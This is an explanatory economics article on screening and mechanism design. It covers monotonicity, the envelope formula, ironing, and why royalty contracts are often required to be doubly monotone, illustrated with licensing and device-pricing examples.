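# Double monotonicity and truthful screening with income-contingent payments

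## What is a screening problem?

A screening problem arises when one party to a deal sets the terms and the other has private information relevant to those terms. For example, a seller may not know how much a buyer values what she is selling, so she offers several contracts and infers his valuation from the one he chooses. Screening is part of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who have private information and will use it to their own advantage. The problem becomes more complex when the item sold later earns income, because part of the price can then depend on that income.

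A contract from the medical device industry has this form. In 2017 Cardiva Medical, a Californian maker of devices that close blood vessels after catheter procedures, bought assets from a developer called Interventional Therapies. *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification* (Ball and Pekkarinen, 2026) gives the terms. Cardiva paid 100,000 dollars at closing and promised a 5% royalty on its net sales of certain products, up to a cap of 7.5 million dollars, which it would reach at 150 million dollars of sales. Cardiva had to report its sales every quarter, and the seller could have an independent accountant check the books. Cardiva owed any underpayment the accountant found and got back any overpayment.

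Sellers often use such terms, even though a lump sum would have made the reports and the accountant unnecessary. Royalties are standard for patents, copyrights and franchises, and *Auctions with contingent payments* (Skrzypacz, 2013) surveys the literature on auctions of this kind, with oil leases as the stock example. Cardiva's owners later sold the company on partly contingent terms. The acquirer agreed to pay 475 million dollars at closing and up to 35 million more depending on sales growth (*Haemonetics to Acquire Cardiva Medical*, Cardiac Interventions Today, 2021).

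One answer is that a royalty gets the seller a better price from a buyer who knows more than she does. It is easier to see how if we start with the simpler case in which the buyer pays everything upfront.

### Two types of buyer and a cash price

Suppose a seller licenses a device design for use in some number of sales territories, q. Economists call q the allocation. In other problems, it is a quality or the probability that the buyer gets a single indivisible asset. The buyer's *type*, θ, is his private information, which we can conveniently measure by the income he expects from each territory. The low type expects 6 thousand dollars per territory and the high type expects 8 thousand. The seller thinks the two types are equally likely.

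A buyer who gets q territories and pays t has utility θq − t. This utility is *quasi-linear*, meaning that the payment is simply subtracted, so a dollar matters equally to both types and they differ only in how much they value territories. Training and support for q territories cost the seller q²/2, so each further territory costs her more than the last. This is the two-type model from Ray (2012), in *Microeconomics 2*, with made-up numbers.

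If the seller could see the buyer's type, she would add territories until the last one cost her as much as it was worth to the buyer. The low type would get 6 territories for 36 and the high type 8 territories for 64. Each would pay what the licence was worth to him, and the seller would earn 18 from the low type and 32 from the high type, or 25 on average.

Now suppose the seller can't observe the buyer's type and offers those same two contracts on a *menu*, a list from which the buyer picks. The contract meant for the high type leaves him with no gain, while the small contract gives him 6 territories, worth 48 to him, for 36. He takes the small one and gains 12, so the seller earns 18 from either type.

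She can get him to choose the large contract by cutting its price from 64 to 52, which gives him a surplus of 12 from either contract. (By the usual convention, an indifferent buyer does what the seller intends.) That 12 is an *information rent*, the surplus a buyer keeps because his type is private. He gets it because the small contract is on the menu. The rent equals the gap between the types times the low type's quantity, or 2 × 6.

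The seller can also make the small contract smaller. Cutting it from 6 territories to 5 loses her 0.5 on a sale to the low type but lets her raise the high type's price by 2. Cutting it from 5 to 4 loses 1.5 and again gains 2. Cutting it from 4 to 3 would lose 2.5 for the same gain, so she stops at 4. In effect, she values a territory sold to the low type at 4, although he values it at 6. The 4 is his virtual value, which is his true value minus the cost of the rents that serving him creates.

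| What the seller does | Low type gets | High type gets | High type's rent | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the type | 6 for 36 | 8 for 64 | 0 | 25 |
| Offers one contract to all | 6 for 36 | 6 for 36 | 12 | 18 |
| Offers the efficient quantities | 6 for 36 | 8 for 52 | 12 | 19 |
| Offers the best menu | 4 for 24 | 8 for 56 | 8 | 20 |
| Sells to the high type only | nothing | 8 for 64 | 0 | 16 |

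The seller's best menu is inefficient. The low type would pay more for a fifth territory than it costs to support, but the seller withholds it solely to make the small contract less attractive to the high type.

### The conditions behind the example

Any menu must meet two kinds of condition. *Participation* requires that each type do at least as well with his own contract as with no contract. *Incentive compatibility* requires that no type gain by choosing the contract meant for another type. In the best menu above, the low type's participation condition binds (he is left with zero), and so does the high type's incentive condition (he is indifferent between the two contracts). The other two conditions hold strictly, since the high type keeps 8 and the low type would lose 8 if he took the large contract.

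Only two of the four conditions bind because of a property called *single crossing*, which means that higher types value an increase in the allocation more. Moving up from 4 territories to 8 is worth 32 to the high type and 24 to the low type. The high type will therefore pay any price for the step that the low type will pay, and only the high type will pay a price above 24 and up to 32, such as the 32 that the seller charges. On a graph with territories along the bottom and price up the side, the high type's indifference curves rise by 8 per territory and the low type's by 6, so a high-type curve and a low-type curve cross at most once.

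Single crossing restricts how quantities can vary with type. For the high type not to want the small contract, his rent must exceed the low type's by at least 2 times the low type's quantity. For the low type not to want the large contract, the difference can be at most 2 times the high type's quantity. Both conditions can hold only if the high type gets at least as many territories as the low type. Ray shows that, with any number of types, incentive compatibility requires an allocation that never decreases as the type rises. This is monotonicity *in type*. It concerns how contracts differ across buyers, which is separate from how one buyer's payment changes with his income.

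The seller cannot do better than a menu by using a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of haggling. This follows from the *revelation principle*, the result that an incentive-compatible direct mechanism can achieve whatever any procedure can. In a *direct mechanism*, the buyer reports his type, and a rule announced in advance determines what he gets and pays. To replace any procedure with a direct mechanism, the seller can work out how each type would behave in the procedure and promise to carry out that behaviour for whichever type the buyer reports. A buyer who lies then gets what he would have got by imitating another type in the original procedure, which he had already found not worth doing. With a single buyer, a direct mechanism is equivalent to a menu, since reporting a type amounts to picking the contract meant for that type.

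The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) credits the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. Several economists, including Roger Myerson, extended it in 1979 to settings where people have only probabilistic beliefs about one another.

As Ray acknowledges, all of this depends heavily on the seller's ability to commit. Once a buyer has picked 8 territories for 56, the seller knows that he would have paid 64 and is tempted to raise the price. A high type who expects her to do so will not reveal himself. Once a buyer has picked 4 for 24, both sides know that he is the low type and that they could split a further gain of 2 by expanding the deal to 6 territories. A high type who expects the seller to offer this expansion will pose as a low type and wait for it. The standard theory assumes that the seller can commit to doing neither.

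### When the income comes later

In the territory example the seller never finds out what the buyer earned. Interventional Therapies could find out, at least roughly and at some cost. That changes what a contract can contain, and the order of events starts to matter. With one buyer, it runs as follows in Ball and Pekkarinen's model:

1. The buyer learns his type, θ.
2. He chooses a contract from the seller's menu, pays its up-front price and receives the asset.
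3. The asset earns its income, π.
4. The buyer reports that income, the seller may audit him, and he makes whatever further payment the contract attaches to the result.

At step 2 the buyer does not know his income, only how likely each level is. The function G(π|θ) gives the probability that a buyer of type θ earns π or less. Ball and Pekkarinen scale types so that θ equals the buyer's expected income, so a buyer of type 6 expects to earn 6. They also assume that the seller and buyer are risk-neutral, meaning that both care only about their average payoffs. Sharing risk therefore has no value in this model, so any benefit of a royalty must come from the buyer's private information.

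The usual assumption is *first-order stochastic dominance*, which is stronger than a higher average. It means that a higher type is more likely to exceed any given level of income. Suppose the asset earns nothing, 5 million dollars or 10 million dollars. The chances are 40%, 40% and 20% for the low type, an average of 4 million, and 20%, 40% and 40% for the high type, an average of 6 million. The high type has an 80% chance of earning at least 5 million, compared with 60% for the low type, and a 40% chance of earning 10 million, compared with 20%. Income still does not reveal the type, because either type can earn any of the three amounts.

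Even so, income is useful to the seller. Suppose she wants to sell to both types. At a cash price of 4 million, the low type is just willing to buy and the high type keeps a rent of 2 million. If she instead charges 2 million up front plus half of whatever the asset earns, the low type expects to pay 2 million in royalties, so his total is still 4 million and he still agrees. The high type expects to pay 3 million in royalties, for a total of 5 million, and his rent drops to 1 million. The seller collects more from the high type without learning his type, because he tends to earn more even if he poses as a low type.

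By the same arithmetic, a royalty of 100% would leave the buyer no rent. But such a royalty is hard to use, because checking income costs money and a buyer who keeps little of what he reports has a strong reason to hide or divert it. The second problem motivates double monotonicity, the rule that neither the payment nor the income the buyer keeps may fall as income rises.

Economists studied buyers who learn in stages before anyone applied the idea to royalties. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 2000) considers consumers who know only the distribution of their valuation when they sign a contract and learn the valuation itself later. An example is a traveller who buys an air ticket weeks ahead, and the seller screens such customers by offering a choice of refund terms. The traveller learns his valuation before he flies, so the seller can still get him to reveal it by making whether he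 gets the seat depend on what he reports. The buyer of an income-earning asset, however, learns his income only after he has the asset, and Ball and Pekkarinen point out that only payments that depend on income can then get him to reveal it.

### Why the seller cannot treat each type separately

The seller with the royalty contract can add a second contract to her menu that sells the asset for a flat 5 million dollars, with no royalty and no audit. The high type is just willing to take it, since he expects to pay 5 million under either contract. The low type, who expects to earn only 4 million, stays with the royalty. The seller collects as much as before and no longer needs to check the high type's books. Ball and Pekkarinen find that the best menu for a single buyer has this general form, with higher up-front prices for contracts with lower royalty caps.

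Suppose instead that the flat fee is meant for the low type and the 50% royalty for the high type, and that the fee is 4 million. The royalty costs the high type 3 million on average, so he will choose it only if the up-front part is at most 1 million. But then the low type expects to pay at most 3 million in total under the royalty contract, which is less than his 4 million fee, so he chooses the royalty too. Changing the prices doesn't help, because the royalty always costs the high type 1 million more than it costs the low type, so any up-front price low enough to attract the high type also attracts the low type. Economists say that such an assignment is not *implementable*, meaning that no up-front prices make it incentive compatible.

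The seller can check every possible swap by hand when there are two types, but a continuum of types has infinitely many pairs. It is easier to find the best contract for each type separately, after subtracting the rents it creates for the types above, which takes only routine calculus. This shortcut works in the territory example. It gives 4 territories to the low type and 8 to the high type, and neither wants to switch once the seller has set the prices. But the method can also produce a reversed pair like the one above, which buyers would exploit. With cash alone, assumptions about how types are distributed, known as regularity, prevent this. With royalties, both the allocation and the terms on which buyers share their income must be ordered correctly across types.

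## With cash payments alone, when can the seller optimise type by type?

When buyers pay only in cash, the seller can choose the best contract for each type separately if the virtual value never falls as the type rises. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) proved this for a seller with one object and several bidders. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) had already found the same condition for a monopolist who sells a good in many qualities, and had worked out what the monopolist should do when it fails.

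A small change to the territory example shows how the argument works. Suppose the buyer's type θ can be any number from 6 to 8, all equally likely, and the seller can license fractions of a territory. For each type she chooses a quantity q(θ) and a price t(θ), which leaves that type a rent of U(θ) = θq(θ) − t(θ).

### Why higher types must get more

The two incentive conditions from the two-type example apply to any pair of types, θ and a lower one θ′. The higher type values each unit at θ − θ′ more, so he will stay with his own contract only if

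U(θ) ≥ U(θ′) + (θ − θ′)q(θ′).

The lower type will stay with his own only if

U(θ′) ≥ U(θ) − (θ − θ′)q(θ).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rents and leaves

(θ − θ′)(q(θ) − q(θ′)) ≥ 0.

Since θ is the higher type, q(θ) must be at least q(θ′). This holds for every pair, so the allocation never decreases as the type rises. The prices cancel out of the argument, so no choice of prices can make an allocation truthful if it decreases anywhere. The argument doesn't require the allocation to be continuous.

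For any utility function, adding the two inequalities shows that the higher type values the move from q(θ′) to q(θ) at least as much as the lower type does. Under single crossing, this is possible only if the move is an increase.

### How the allocation determines the rents

The same two inequalities also put bounds on how much the rents of two types can differ:

(θ − θ′)q(θ′) ≤ U(θ) − U(θ′) ≤ (θ − θ′)q(θ).

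In the two-type example, with quantities of 4 and 8, the gap could be anything from 8 to 16, and the seller chose 8. With a continuum of types she has no such choice. To see why, cut the range from 6 to 8 into 1,000 equal steps, apply the bounds to each step and add them up. The total of the lower bounds and the total of the upper bounds then differ by one step's width times the overall rise in quantity, or 0.002 × 4 = 0.008. With finer steps the gap shrinks to nothing, and both totals converge on the area under the allocation. If θ₀ is the lowest type, then

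U(θ) = U(θ₀) + ∫ q(s) ds, with the integral running from θ₀ to θ.

This is the *envelope formula*. It means that a buyer's rent rises with his type at a rate equal to the quantity he gets, because a slightly higher type values the same q(θ) units a little more. The higher type may also choose a slightly different contract, but this adds nothing to first order because the original contract was already the best one for type θ.

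Textbooks used to derive such formulas by applying calculus to the buyer's choice, which requires his options to form a smooth range. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the set of options needs no structure. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, states their result as requiring only that the payoff from each option be differentiable in the type, with a single bound on the slopes of all the payoffs. The buyer can therefore choose among things much more complicated than quantities, such as entire schedules of royalties.

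The envelope formula also determines the prices. Since the price is what the buyer's allocation is worth to him minus his rent,

t(θ) = θq(θ) − U(θ₀) − ∫ q(s) ds.

Once the seller has picked an allocation, she can only raise or lower all the prices together, and she will raise them until the lowest type is just willing to take part. Myerson derived the *revenue equivalence theorem* as a corollary. Any two selling procedures that allocate the object in the same way and leave the lowest types the same rent earn the seller the same expected revenue.

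Some presentations write the price as an integral of s times the slope of q, which is valid only if the allocation is smooth enough. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, give a simple counterexample. A buyer gets nothing if his type is at most 1/2 and one unit otherwise. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the integral gives a price of zero, but the correct price for the unit is 1/2. The formula above gives the right price because the area under an allocation that jumps is still well defined. Jumps matter in practice because any take-it-or-leave-it price produces one.

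### Why no lie pays

So far, incentive compatibility implies a non-decreasing allocation and rents that follow the envelope formula. The reverse also holds. Suppose the seller picks any non-decreasing allocation and sets prices by the formula. A buyer of type θ who takes the contract for θ′ gets U(θ′) + (θ − θ′)q(θ′). Subtracting this from his truthful rent gives

∫ (q(s) − q(θ′)) ds, with the integral running from θ′ to θ.

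If the buyer understates his type, every s in the range is above θ′, so q(s) is at least q(θ′) and the integral cannot be negative. If he overstates it, q(s) is at most q(θ′), but the integral runs from a higher type to a lower one, which reverses the sign, so it still cannot be negative. No buyer therefore gains from any lie, and an allocation is implementable with cash if and only if it is non-decreasing in type.

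This proof also uses single crossing. With a general utility function, the rates at which the buyer's payoff rises with his type replace the quantities inside the integral. Single crossing ensures that this rate is higher at larger quantities, so the sign is the same as before. Without single crossing, a menu can make every small lie unprofitable and a large one profitable. *Monotone Allocations without Single-Crossing* (Araujo, Parra and Vieira, 2026) studies this problem.

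The envelope formula does not ensure truthful reporting without monotonicity. Suppose types run from 0 to 1 and the seller gives type θ the quantity 1 − θ. Under the envelope formula, she pays a buyer who reports r the amount r²/2, so a buyer of type θ who reports r gets θ(1 − r) + r²/2. The slope of this payoff with respect to r is zero at r = θ, but that point is a minimum. A buyer who misreports by d in either direction gains d²/2.

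Sinander credits Mirrlees (1976) and Spence (1974) with the first proof that every non-decreasing allocation is implementable when buyers have quasi-linear utility. *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems* (Guesnerie and Laffont, 1984) extends the result to buyers for whom the value of a dollar can depend on how much they have paid. It considers allocations that are smooth except at isolated points, and it has to limit how fast a buyer's willingness to trade money for quantity can change as payments grow. Without that limit, the compensation needed for successive types to report truthfully could become infinite before the highest type is reached.

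### Charging each type for the rents above him

The seller still has to choose among the non-decreasing allocations. Her profit from type θ is his price minus her cost, t(θ) − q(θ)²/2. Writing the price as value minus rent turns this into θq(θ) − q(θ)²/2 − U(θ), so she needs the average rent across types. Integration by parts gives

average rent = U(θ₀) + ∫ (1 − F(s))q(s) ds,

where F(s) is the share of types at or below s. (This step is safe even if the allocation jumps, because the rent itself never does.) Each type's quantity counts once for every type above him, because all of them could have posed as him.

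Now let f(θ) be the density of types at θ and let h(θ) = (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) be the inverse hazard rate, the mass of types above θ relative to the density at θ. The seller's expected profit becomes

∫ [(θ − h(θ))q(θ) − q(θ)²/2] f(θ) dθ − U(θ₀).

The term θ − h(θ) is Myerson's virtual value, and the whole expression in square brackets is the *virtual surplus*. Mussa and Rosen call θ − h(θ) marginal revenue and explain it through the usual monopoly trade-off. Suppose the seller gives one more unit to buyers with types between θ and θ + dθ, who number f(θ)dθ. She can charge each of them θ more, but she must cut the price by dθ for everyone above them, who number 1 − F(θ). Dividing the net gain by f(θ)dθ gives θ − h(θ).

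When types are spread evenly from 6 to 8, the density is 1/2 and the mass above θ is (8 − θ)/2, so h(θ) is 8 − θ and the virtual value is 2θ − 8. The seller maximises (2θ − 8)q − q²/2 for each type by choosing q = 2θ − 8. Because q rises with the type, she can implement it, and the price formula gives t = θ² − 12.

| Type | Efficient territories | Territories on the best menu | Price | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
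| 6 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 37 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 52 | 12 |

The lowest and highest types get the same quantities as in the two-type example. But the highest type keeps a rent of 12 instead of 8, because the types just below him now have larger contracts that he could take. Only the highest type gets the efficient quantity, since there is no higher type who could pose as him.

### Regularity and the hazard rate

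Maximising the virtual surplus type by type ignores the requirement that the allocation be non-decreasing, so the resulting profit is at least as high as any menu could earn. If the allocation is non-decreasing anyway, the seller can implement it, and no other menu earns more. The quantity that maximises virtual surplus rises and falls with the virtual value, θ − h(θ), so the allocation is non-decreasing if the virtual value never falls as θ rises. Myerson calls a problem *regular* if the virtual value strictly increases in θ.

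The rule is even simpler when the seller has one indivisible asset. The allocation is then the probability that the buyer gets the asset, and the seller's profit is proportional to that probability, so she sells for certain if the virtual value exceeds the asset's value to her and otherwise keeps it. In the regular case she can do this by posting a price. In Myerson's example, the buyer's type θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the seller has no use for the asset. The virtual value is 2θ − 100, so she charges 50 and earns 25 on average. She turns away a buyer who would pay 40 because she would have to offer the same price to buyers who now pay 50.

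With several bidders, the asset goes to the one with the highest virtual value, who may not be the one who values it most. Suppose one bidder's type is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and is 60, while another's is spread evenly from 0 to 60 and is 45. Their virtual values are 20 and 30, so the second bidder wins. The seller handicaps the first bidder because he is more likely to be hiding a high valuation. Regularity guarantees that reporting a higher type never lowers a bidder's chance of winning, so the allocation is again monotone in type.

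Many papers assume the *monotone hazard rate* condition, which is stronger than regularity and requires that h never increase. (The hazard rate is f/(1 − F). In reliability studies, it measures how likely a part that has lasted to a given age is to fail at that age.) If h never increases, θ − h(θ) rises at least as fast as θ, so the problem is regular. Regularity also allows h to increase, as long as it does so more slowly than θ.

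The monotone hazard rate condition and regularity both allow the density of types to rise or stay flat, but regularity allows it to fall more steeply. Where the density is smooth, the virtual value has slope 2 + (1 − F)f′/f², where f′ is the slope of the density. The monotone hazard rate condition requires the virtual value's slope to be at least 1, while regularity only requires it to be positive, so the density can fall almost twice as steeply under regularity. For example, suppose that types start at 1 and the share above θ is 1/θ³. Then h(θ) = θ/3 is increasing, so the monotone hazard rate condition fails. The virtual value, 2θ/3, is also increasing, so the seller can still optimise type by type.

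### A menu that buyers would exploit

Regularity fails when the density drops sharply enough. Suppose a manufacturer sells a device in different qualities, and a device of quality q costs her q²/2 to make. Buyers' types run from 0 to 1, with density 1.5 below 1/2 and 0.5 above it, so three quarters of buyers are in the lower half. A buyer of type θ values quality q at θq. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

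Below 1/2, the mass of higher types is 1 − 1.5θ, so h is 2/3 − θ and the virtual value is 2θ − 2/3. Above 1/2, the mass of higher types is (1 − θ)/2, so h is 1 − θ and the virtual value is 2θ − 1. The virtual value rises within each half but drops from 1/3 to 0 at the boundary. Offering a given quality just below or just above the boundary gives the same rents to the quarter of buyers with higher types. But just above it, the seller has only a third as many buyers to charge for that quality, so the rent cost per buyer served triples from 1/6 to 1/2.

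For each type, the seller's best quality equals the virtual value, or zero if the virtual value is negative. Types below 1/3 get nothing. Quality then rises to 1/3 for types just below 1/2, drops to zero just above 1/2, and rises again to 1 for the highest type. If buyers reported truthfully, this menu would earn about $46,300 per buyer.

Not all buyers would choose the contracts meant for them. The envelope formula gives a type just above 1/2 a rent of 1/36, or about 28,000 dollars, but his device has almost no quality, so the seller has to provide nearly all of that rent in cash. Every buyer below 1/2 would rather have this cash than his own contract. Buyers from 1/2 to 5/6 do better with the contract for types just below 1/2, and only those above 5/6 choose as the seller intended. She pays three quarters of her customers to take almost nothing, and her profit falls to about 10,800 dollars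 per buyer. Different prices might reduce the loss, but none could make buyers choose the intended qualities, because the allocation decreases at 1/2.

### Ironing

The seller must therefore find the best allocation that never decreases. Mussa and Rosen showed that she should give the same quality to a group of neighbouring types around the drop and keep the type-by-type solution everywhere else. Economists call the group a pool or a bunch, and they call the procedure *ironing* because it flattens the part of the schedule that decreases.

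Two conditions determine the pool. The pooled quality must match the type-by-type solution at each end of the pool, so that the schedule has no jumps. The average virtual value within the pool must also equal the marginal cost of quality, which here is the pooled quality. If the average were higher, the seller could gain by raising quality a little for the whole pool, and if it were lower, she could gain by cutting it a little.

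Call the pooled quality c. The first condition puts the lower end of the pool at a = 1/3 + c/2 and the upper end at b = 1/2 + c/2. Between a and 1/2 the virtual values exceed c, and the excess, weighted by the density, adds up to 1.5(1/2 − a)². Between 1/2 and b they fall short of c by a total of 0.5(b − 1/2)². The second condition makes these equal, which means that b − 1/2 must be √3 times 1/2 − a. Substituting for a and b gives c = (3 − √3)/6, or about 0.211. The pool runs from about 0.439 to 0.606 and contains about 14% of buyers. (Mussa and Rosen assume a continuous density, but one that fell very steeply around 1/2 would give almost the same pool.)

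| Menu | Profit per buyer (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Type-by-type solution, if buyers were truthful | 46,300 |
| Type-by-type solution, with buyers choosing freely | 10,800 |
| Nothing below type 1/2, type-by-type solution above | 41,700 |
| Type-by-type solution, but with quality held at 1/3 from type 1/2 to 2/3 | 44,800 |
| Ironed menu | 45,700 |

The ironed menu earns only about 1% less than the unattainable type-by-type solution. It also earns more than two simpler repairs. Excluding the lower half of the market loses the sales to those buyers, and holding quality at 1/3 until the upper schedule reaches that level gives types just above 1/2 too much quality.

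The pool appears on the seller's price list as a jump in the price of extra quality. As quality increases towards 0.211, the price per additional unit rises gradually to 0.439. At 0.211 it jumps to 0.606, then keeps rising. A buyer of type 0.5 buys all the quality priced below 0.5 per unit, so he stops at the jump, as does everyone else in the pool.

Myerson's version of ironing finds the pool with a graph. The graph orders buyers from the lowest type to the highest and plots the running total of their virtual values against the share of buyers counted so far. The slope at each point is that buyer's virtual value, so in a regular problem the curve bends upwards throughout. In the example, it has a kink at 75% of buyers, where the slope drops from 1/3 to 0. A string pulled tight against the curve from below follows it except between about 66% and 80% of buyers, where the string bridges the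 kink in a straight line of slope 0.211. The slope of the string is the ironed virtual value, and the seller can use it to optimise type by type.

Ironing works because the profit calculated from the ironed values is never less than the true profit of a non-decreasing allocation, and the two are equal if the allocation is constant along the straight stretch. The allocation that maximises the calculated profit is constant there, so it earns that profit, and no other non-decreasing allocation can earn more.

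### Optimising by quality instead of by type

*Optimal Bunching without Optimal Control* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 2006) derives the same menu without ironing. It builds on Goldman, Leland and Sibley's idea of choosing a type for each quality rather than a quality for each type. The seller treats each small increment of quality as a separate product with its own price. If she charges p per unit for the increment at quality level x, everyone with a type above p buys it, and each unit costs her x to provide. She therefore picks p to maximise (p − x)(1 − F(p)), as a monopolist with a single product would.

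In the example, this profit has two peaks for low levels of quality, one at a price below 1/2 that reaches much of the large lower group and one at a price above 1/2 that reaches only the upper group. The lower price earns more for quality increments below 0.211, and the higher price earns more above that. At 0.211 the two tie and the best price jumps from 0.439 to 0.606, so buyers whose types lie between those prices are pooled at quality 0.211.

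This method has its own monotonicity requirement, since the price must rise from each increment to the next for buyers to purchase them in order. But Nöldeke and Samuelson show that, in models like this one, the requirement is met automatically if the virtual surplus is strictly concave in quality. The virtual surplus is strictly concave here because each increment costs the seller more than the one before. So a seller who can't optimise separately for each type may still be able to do so for each increment of quality.

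### How much can pooling cost?

If an allocation decreases over several ranges of types, the seller may need several pools. Guesnerie and Laffont give an algorithm for any finite number of them. It irons each peak separately if the resulting allocation is non-decreasing, and otherwise merges neighbouring peaks into a larger pool.

In the worst case, the pool includes every type. Guesnerie and Laffont's example is a firm run by its own workers, who want the highest possible income per worker. A government decides how many people the firm employs and can tax or subsidise it, but doesn't know how productive the firm is. The government would like more productive firms to employ more people. But each extra worker adds less to output than the average worker produces, so hiring one lowers income per worker, and lowers it more in a more productive firm. More productive firms are therefore more reluctant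 to expand, and the government can only implement allocations that give them no more workers than less productive firms. The best of these gives every firm the same number, so the government gains nothing by asking firms how productive they are.

Pooling lost little in the device example because the type-by-type solution violated monotonicity at only one point. In the workers' firm, the solution violates it everywhere, so the firm does no better with a menu than with a single contract.

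### Side bets on something correlated with the type

All of this assumes that the seller cannot tie payments to anything correlated with the buyer's type. Myerson uses an auction to show how much this assumption matters. Two bidders each value the object at either 10 or 100, and each thinks there is a two-thirds chance that his rival's value is the same as his own.

The seller sells to a bidder with the highest value at that value, and she makes anyone who reports 10 accept a side bet. He pays her 30 if his rival reports 100 and receives 15 if his rival reports 10. A bidder whose value is 10 breaks even on the bet on average, since he has a one-third chance of losing 30 and a two-thirds chance of winning 15. A bidder who values the object at 100 but reports 10 faces the opposite odds and expects to lose 15, which cancels his expected gain from buying at the lower price. Neither type keeps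 any rent, and the seller collects the full value of the object, 70 on average.

The scheme depends on the seller sometimes paying the bidders. Myerson shows that if she can only take money from them, she can earn at most about 66.7, which she does by refusing to sell when both report 10. Restricting the form of payments thus brings back the usual inefficiency. Income that an asset earns after the sale can serve the same purpose as the rival's report, because it too is correlated with what the buyer knew.

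## What does double monotonicity require, and why impose it?

Double monotonicity limits how strongly the buyer's payment can respond to income. When the asset earns more, the buyer must pay at least as much and keep at least as much, so each extra dollar of income raises his payment by between 0 and 1 dollar. With no limit, the seller could use the income for a side bet like the one in Myerson's auction and leave the buyer no rent.

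The asset in the earlier example earns nothing, $5 million or $10 million. The low type's chances of these outcomes are 40%, 40% and 20%, so he expects $4 million. The high type's chances are 20%, 40% and 40%, so he expects $6 million. The seller offers the asset either for a flat $6 million or for $4 million plus a bet. Under the bet, she pays the buyer $3.33 million if the asset earns nothing, and he pays her $6.67 million if it earns $10 million. The low type breaks even on the bet on average. The high type would lose an average of $2 million on it, so either contract would cost him $6 million on average. He takes the flat price, the low type takes the bet, and neither keeps any rent.

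The problem arises when the low type happens to earn a high income. If his asset earns 10 million dollars, he owes 10.67 million and loses 0.67 million. If it earns 5 million, he owes 4 million and keeps 1 million. He would therefore rather destroy 5 million dollars of income than let the seller observe it. Double monotonicity rules out this bet because the payment rises by 6.67 million when income rises by only 5 million.

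### Which contracts pass

Let P(π) be the buyer's total payment when the asset earns π. Double monotonicity requires that P(π) and π − P(π) both be non-decreasing in π. The payment therefore can't jump, since a jump down would break the first requirement and a jump up would break the second. Its slope s lies between 0 and 1, and so does the retained slope, 1 − s. The up-front price doesn't affect either requirement, because it raises the payment by the same amount at every income.

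The table shows the results of the test for six contracts, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Debt gives the seller the first 4 million the asset earns. A call option gives her everything above a *strike price*, which is also 4 million here.

| Contract | Pays at 0 | At 2 | At 4 | At 6 | At 8 | Double monotone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Half of income | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
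| Call option above 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Half of income, capped at 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| All income if below 5, otherwise nothing | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | No, the payment falls |
| 3 if income reaches 5, otherwise nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | No, the buyer's share falls |

The debt and call option rows add up to the asset's income, so if the seller holds one of these claims, the buyer holds the other. Swapping what the two sides receive turns any double monotone contract into another double monotone contract. Papers can therefore impose the same condition whether the informed party buys or sells the security.

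Cardiva's royalty satisfies double monotonicity if we count sales as income, because its slope is 0.05 up to the cap and zero beyond it. The slope is steeper when measured against profit. If Cardiva made 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales before royalties, the royalty would take a quarter of any extra profit. On a product with a margin below 5 cents per dollar, the royalty would exceed the extra profit.

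Double monotonicity does not stop the buyer from losing money. Many papers add a condition called *limited liability*, which caps the payment at what the asset has earned and prevents the seller from paying the buyer. *Bidding with Securities* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2005) imposes both conditions, so the payment is zero when income is zero and has a slope between 0 and 1. Ball and Pekkarinen impose only a slope condition, and their buyer pays cash up front that he may never earn back.

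### Origins in corporate finance

The condition comes from research on what a firm should sell to its investors. In 1990, Robert Innes studied an entrepreneur who raises money and then decides how hard to work. If limited liability is the only restriction, the contract that best motivates the entrepreneur is like the fifth row of the table. Investors take everything if income is below a threshold and nothing otherwise, so he works hard to reach it. When Innes also required that the payment to investors never fall as income rises, the best contract became ordinary debt.

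In Innes's model the entrepreneur has no private information when he signs. Nachman and Noe (1994), in *Optimal Design of Securities under Asymmetric Information*, studied a firm that knows more about its prospects than investors do and must choose a security to sell to them. Nachman and Noe found that debt is optimal if and only if better prospects satisfy *conditional stochastic dominance*, which means that among firms whose income has passed any given level, a better firm is more likely to pass any higher level.

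DeMarzo and colleagues brought the condition to auctions, where the informed parties are the bidders, and used it to define the set of securities they rank by steepness. Figueroa and Inostroza, in *Optimal screening with securities* (2026), apply it to a single informed investor who pays cash for a claim on an asset's future income. By then the condition was a standard assumption, and most papers justify it in a footnote or short paragraph.

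### Sabotage, loans and burnt money

The usual justification is that a contract outside these limits would tempt someone to tamper with the income. If the payment falls as income rises, the seller gains by holding income down and the buyer gains by inflating it. Under the fifth contract in the table, the seller receives 4 million if the asset earns 4 million and nothing if it earns 5 million, so she would want to keep income from reaching 5 million. If the asset has earned 4 million, the buyer can borrow 1 million, pass it off as income, owe the seller nothing and repay the loan, which leaves him with 4 million instead of zero.

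If the payment rises faster than income, the buyer gains by making income look smaller. Under the last contract in the table, a buyer whose asset earns 6 million keeps 3 million. If he destroys a little over 1 million, he stays below the threshold and keeps nearly 5 million.

These arguments apply only if someone can alter the income before it is measured. In Ball and Pekkarinen's model, an audit reveals income without error, so it would detect a false report but not money that the buyer burned or diverted before it reached the accounts.

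The case against steep payments is stronger than the case against falling ones. The buyer runs the asset and keeps its books, so he can destroy or hide income on his own. A seller can sabotage the asset only if she still has some control over it, as a licensor does when she supplies parts or training. Borrowing to inflate income works only if the auditor mistakes the loan for earnings. Still, some contracts include steep payments. Drug licences often require lump sums when sales pass a threshold, which violates double monotonicity. The parties evidently accept that the buyer may be tempted to keep reported sales below the threshold.

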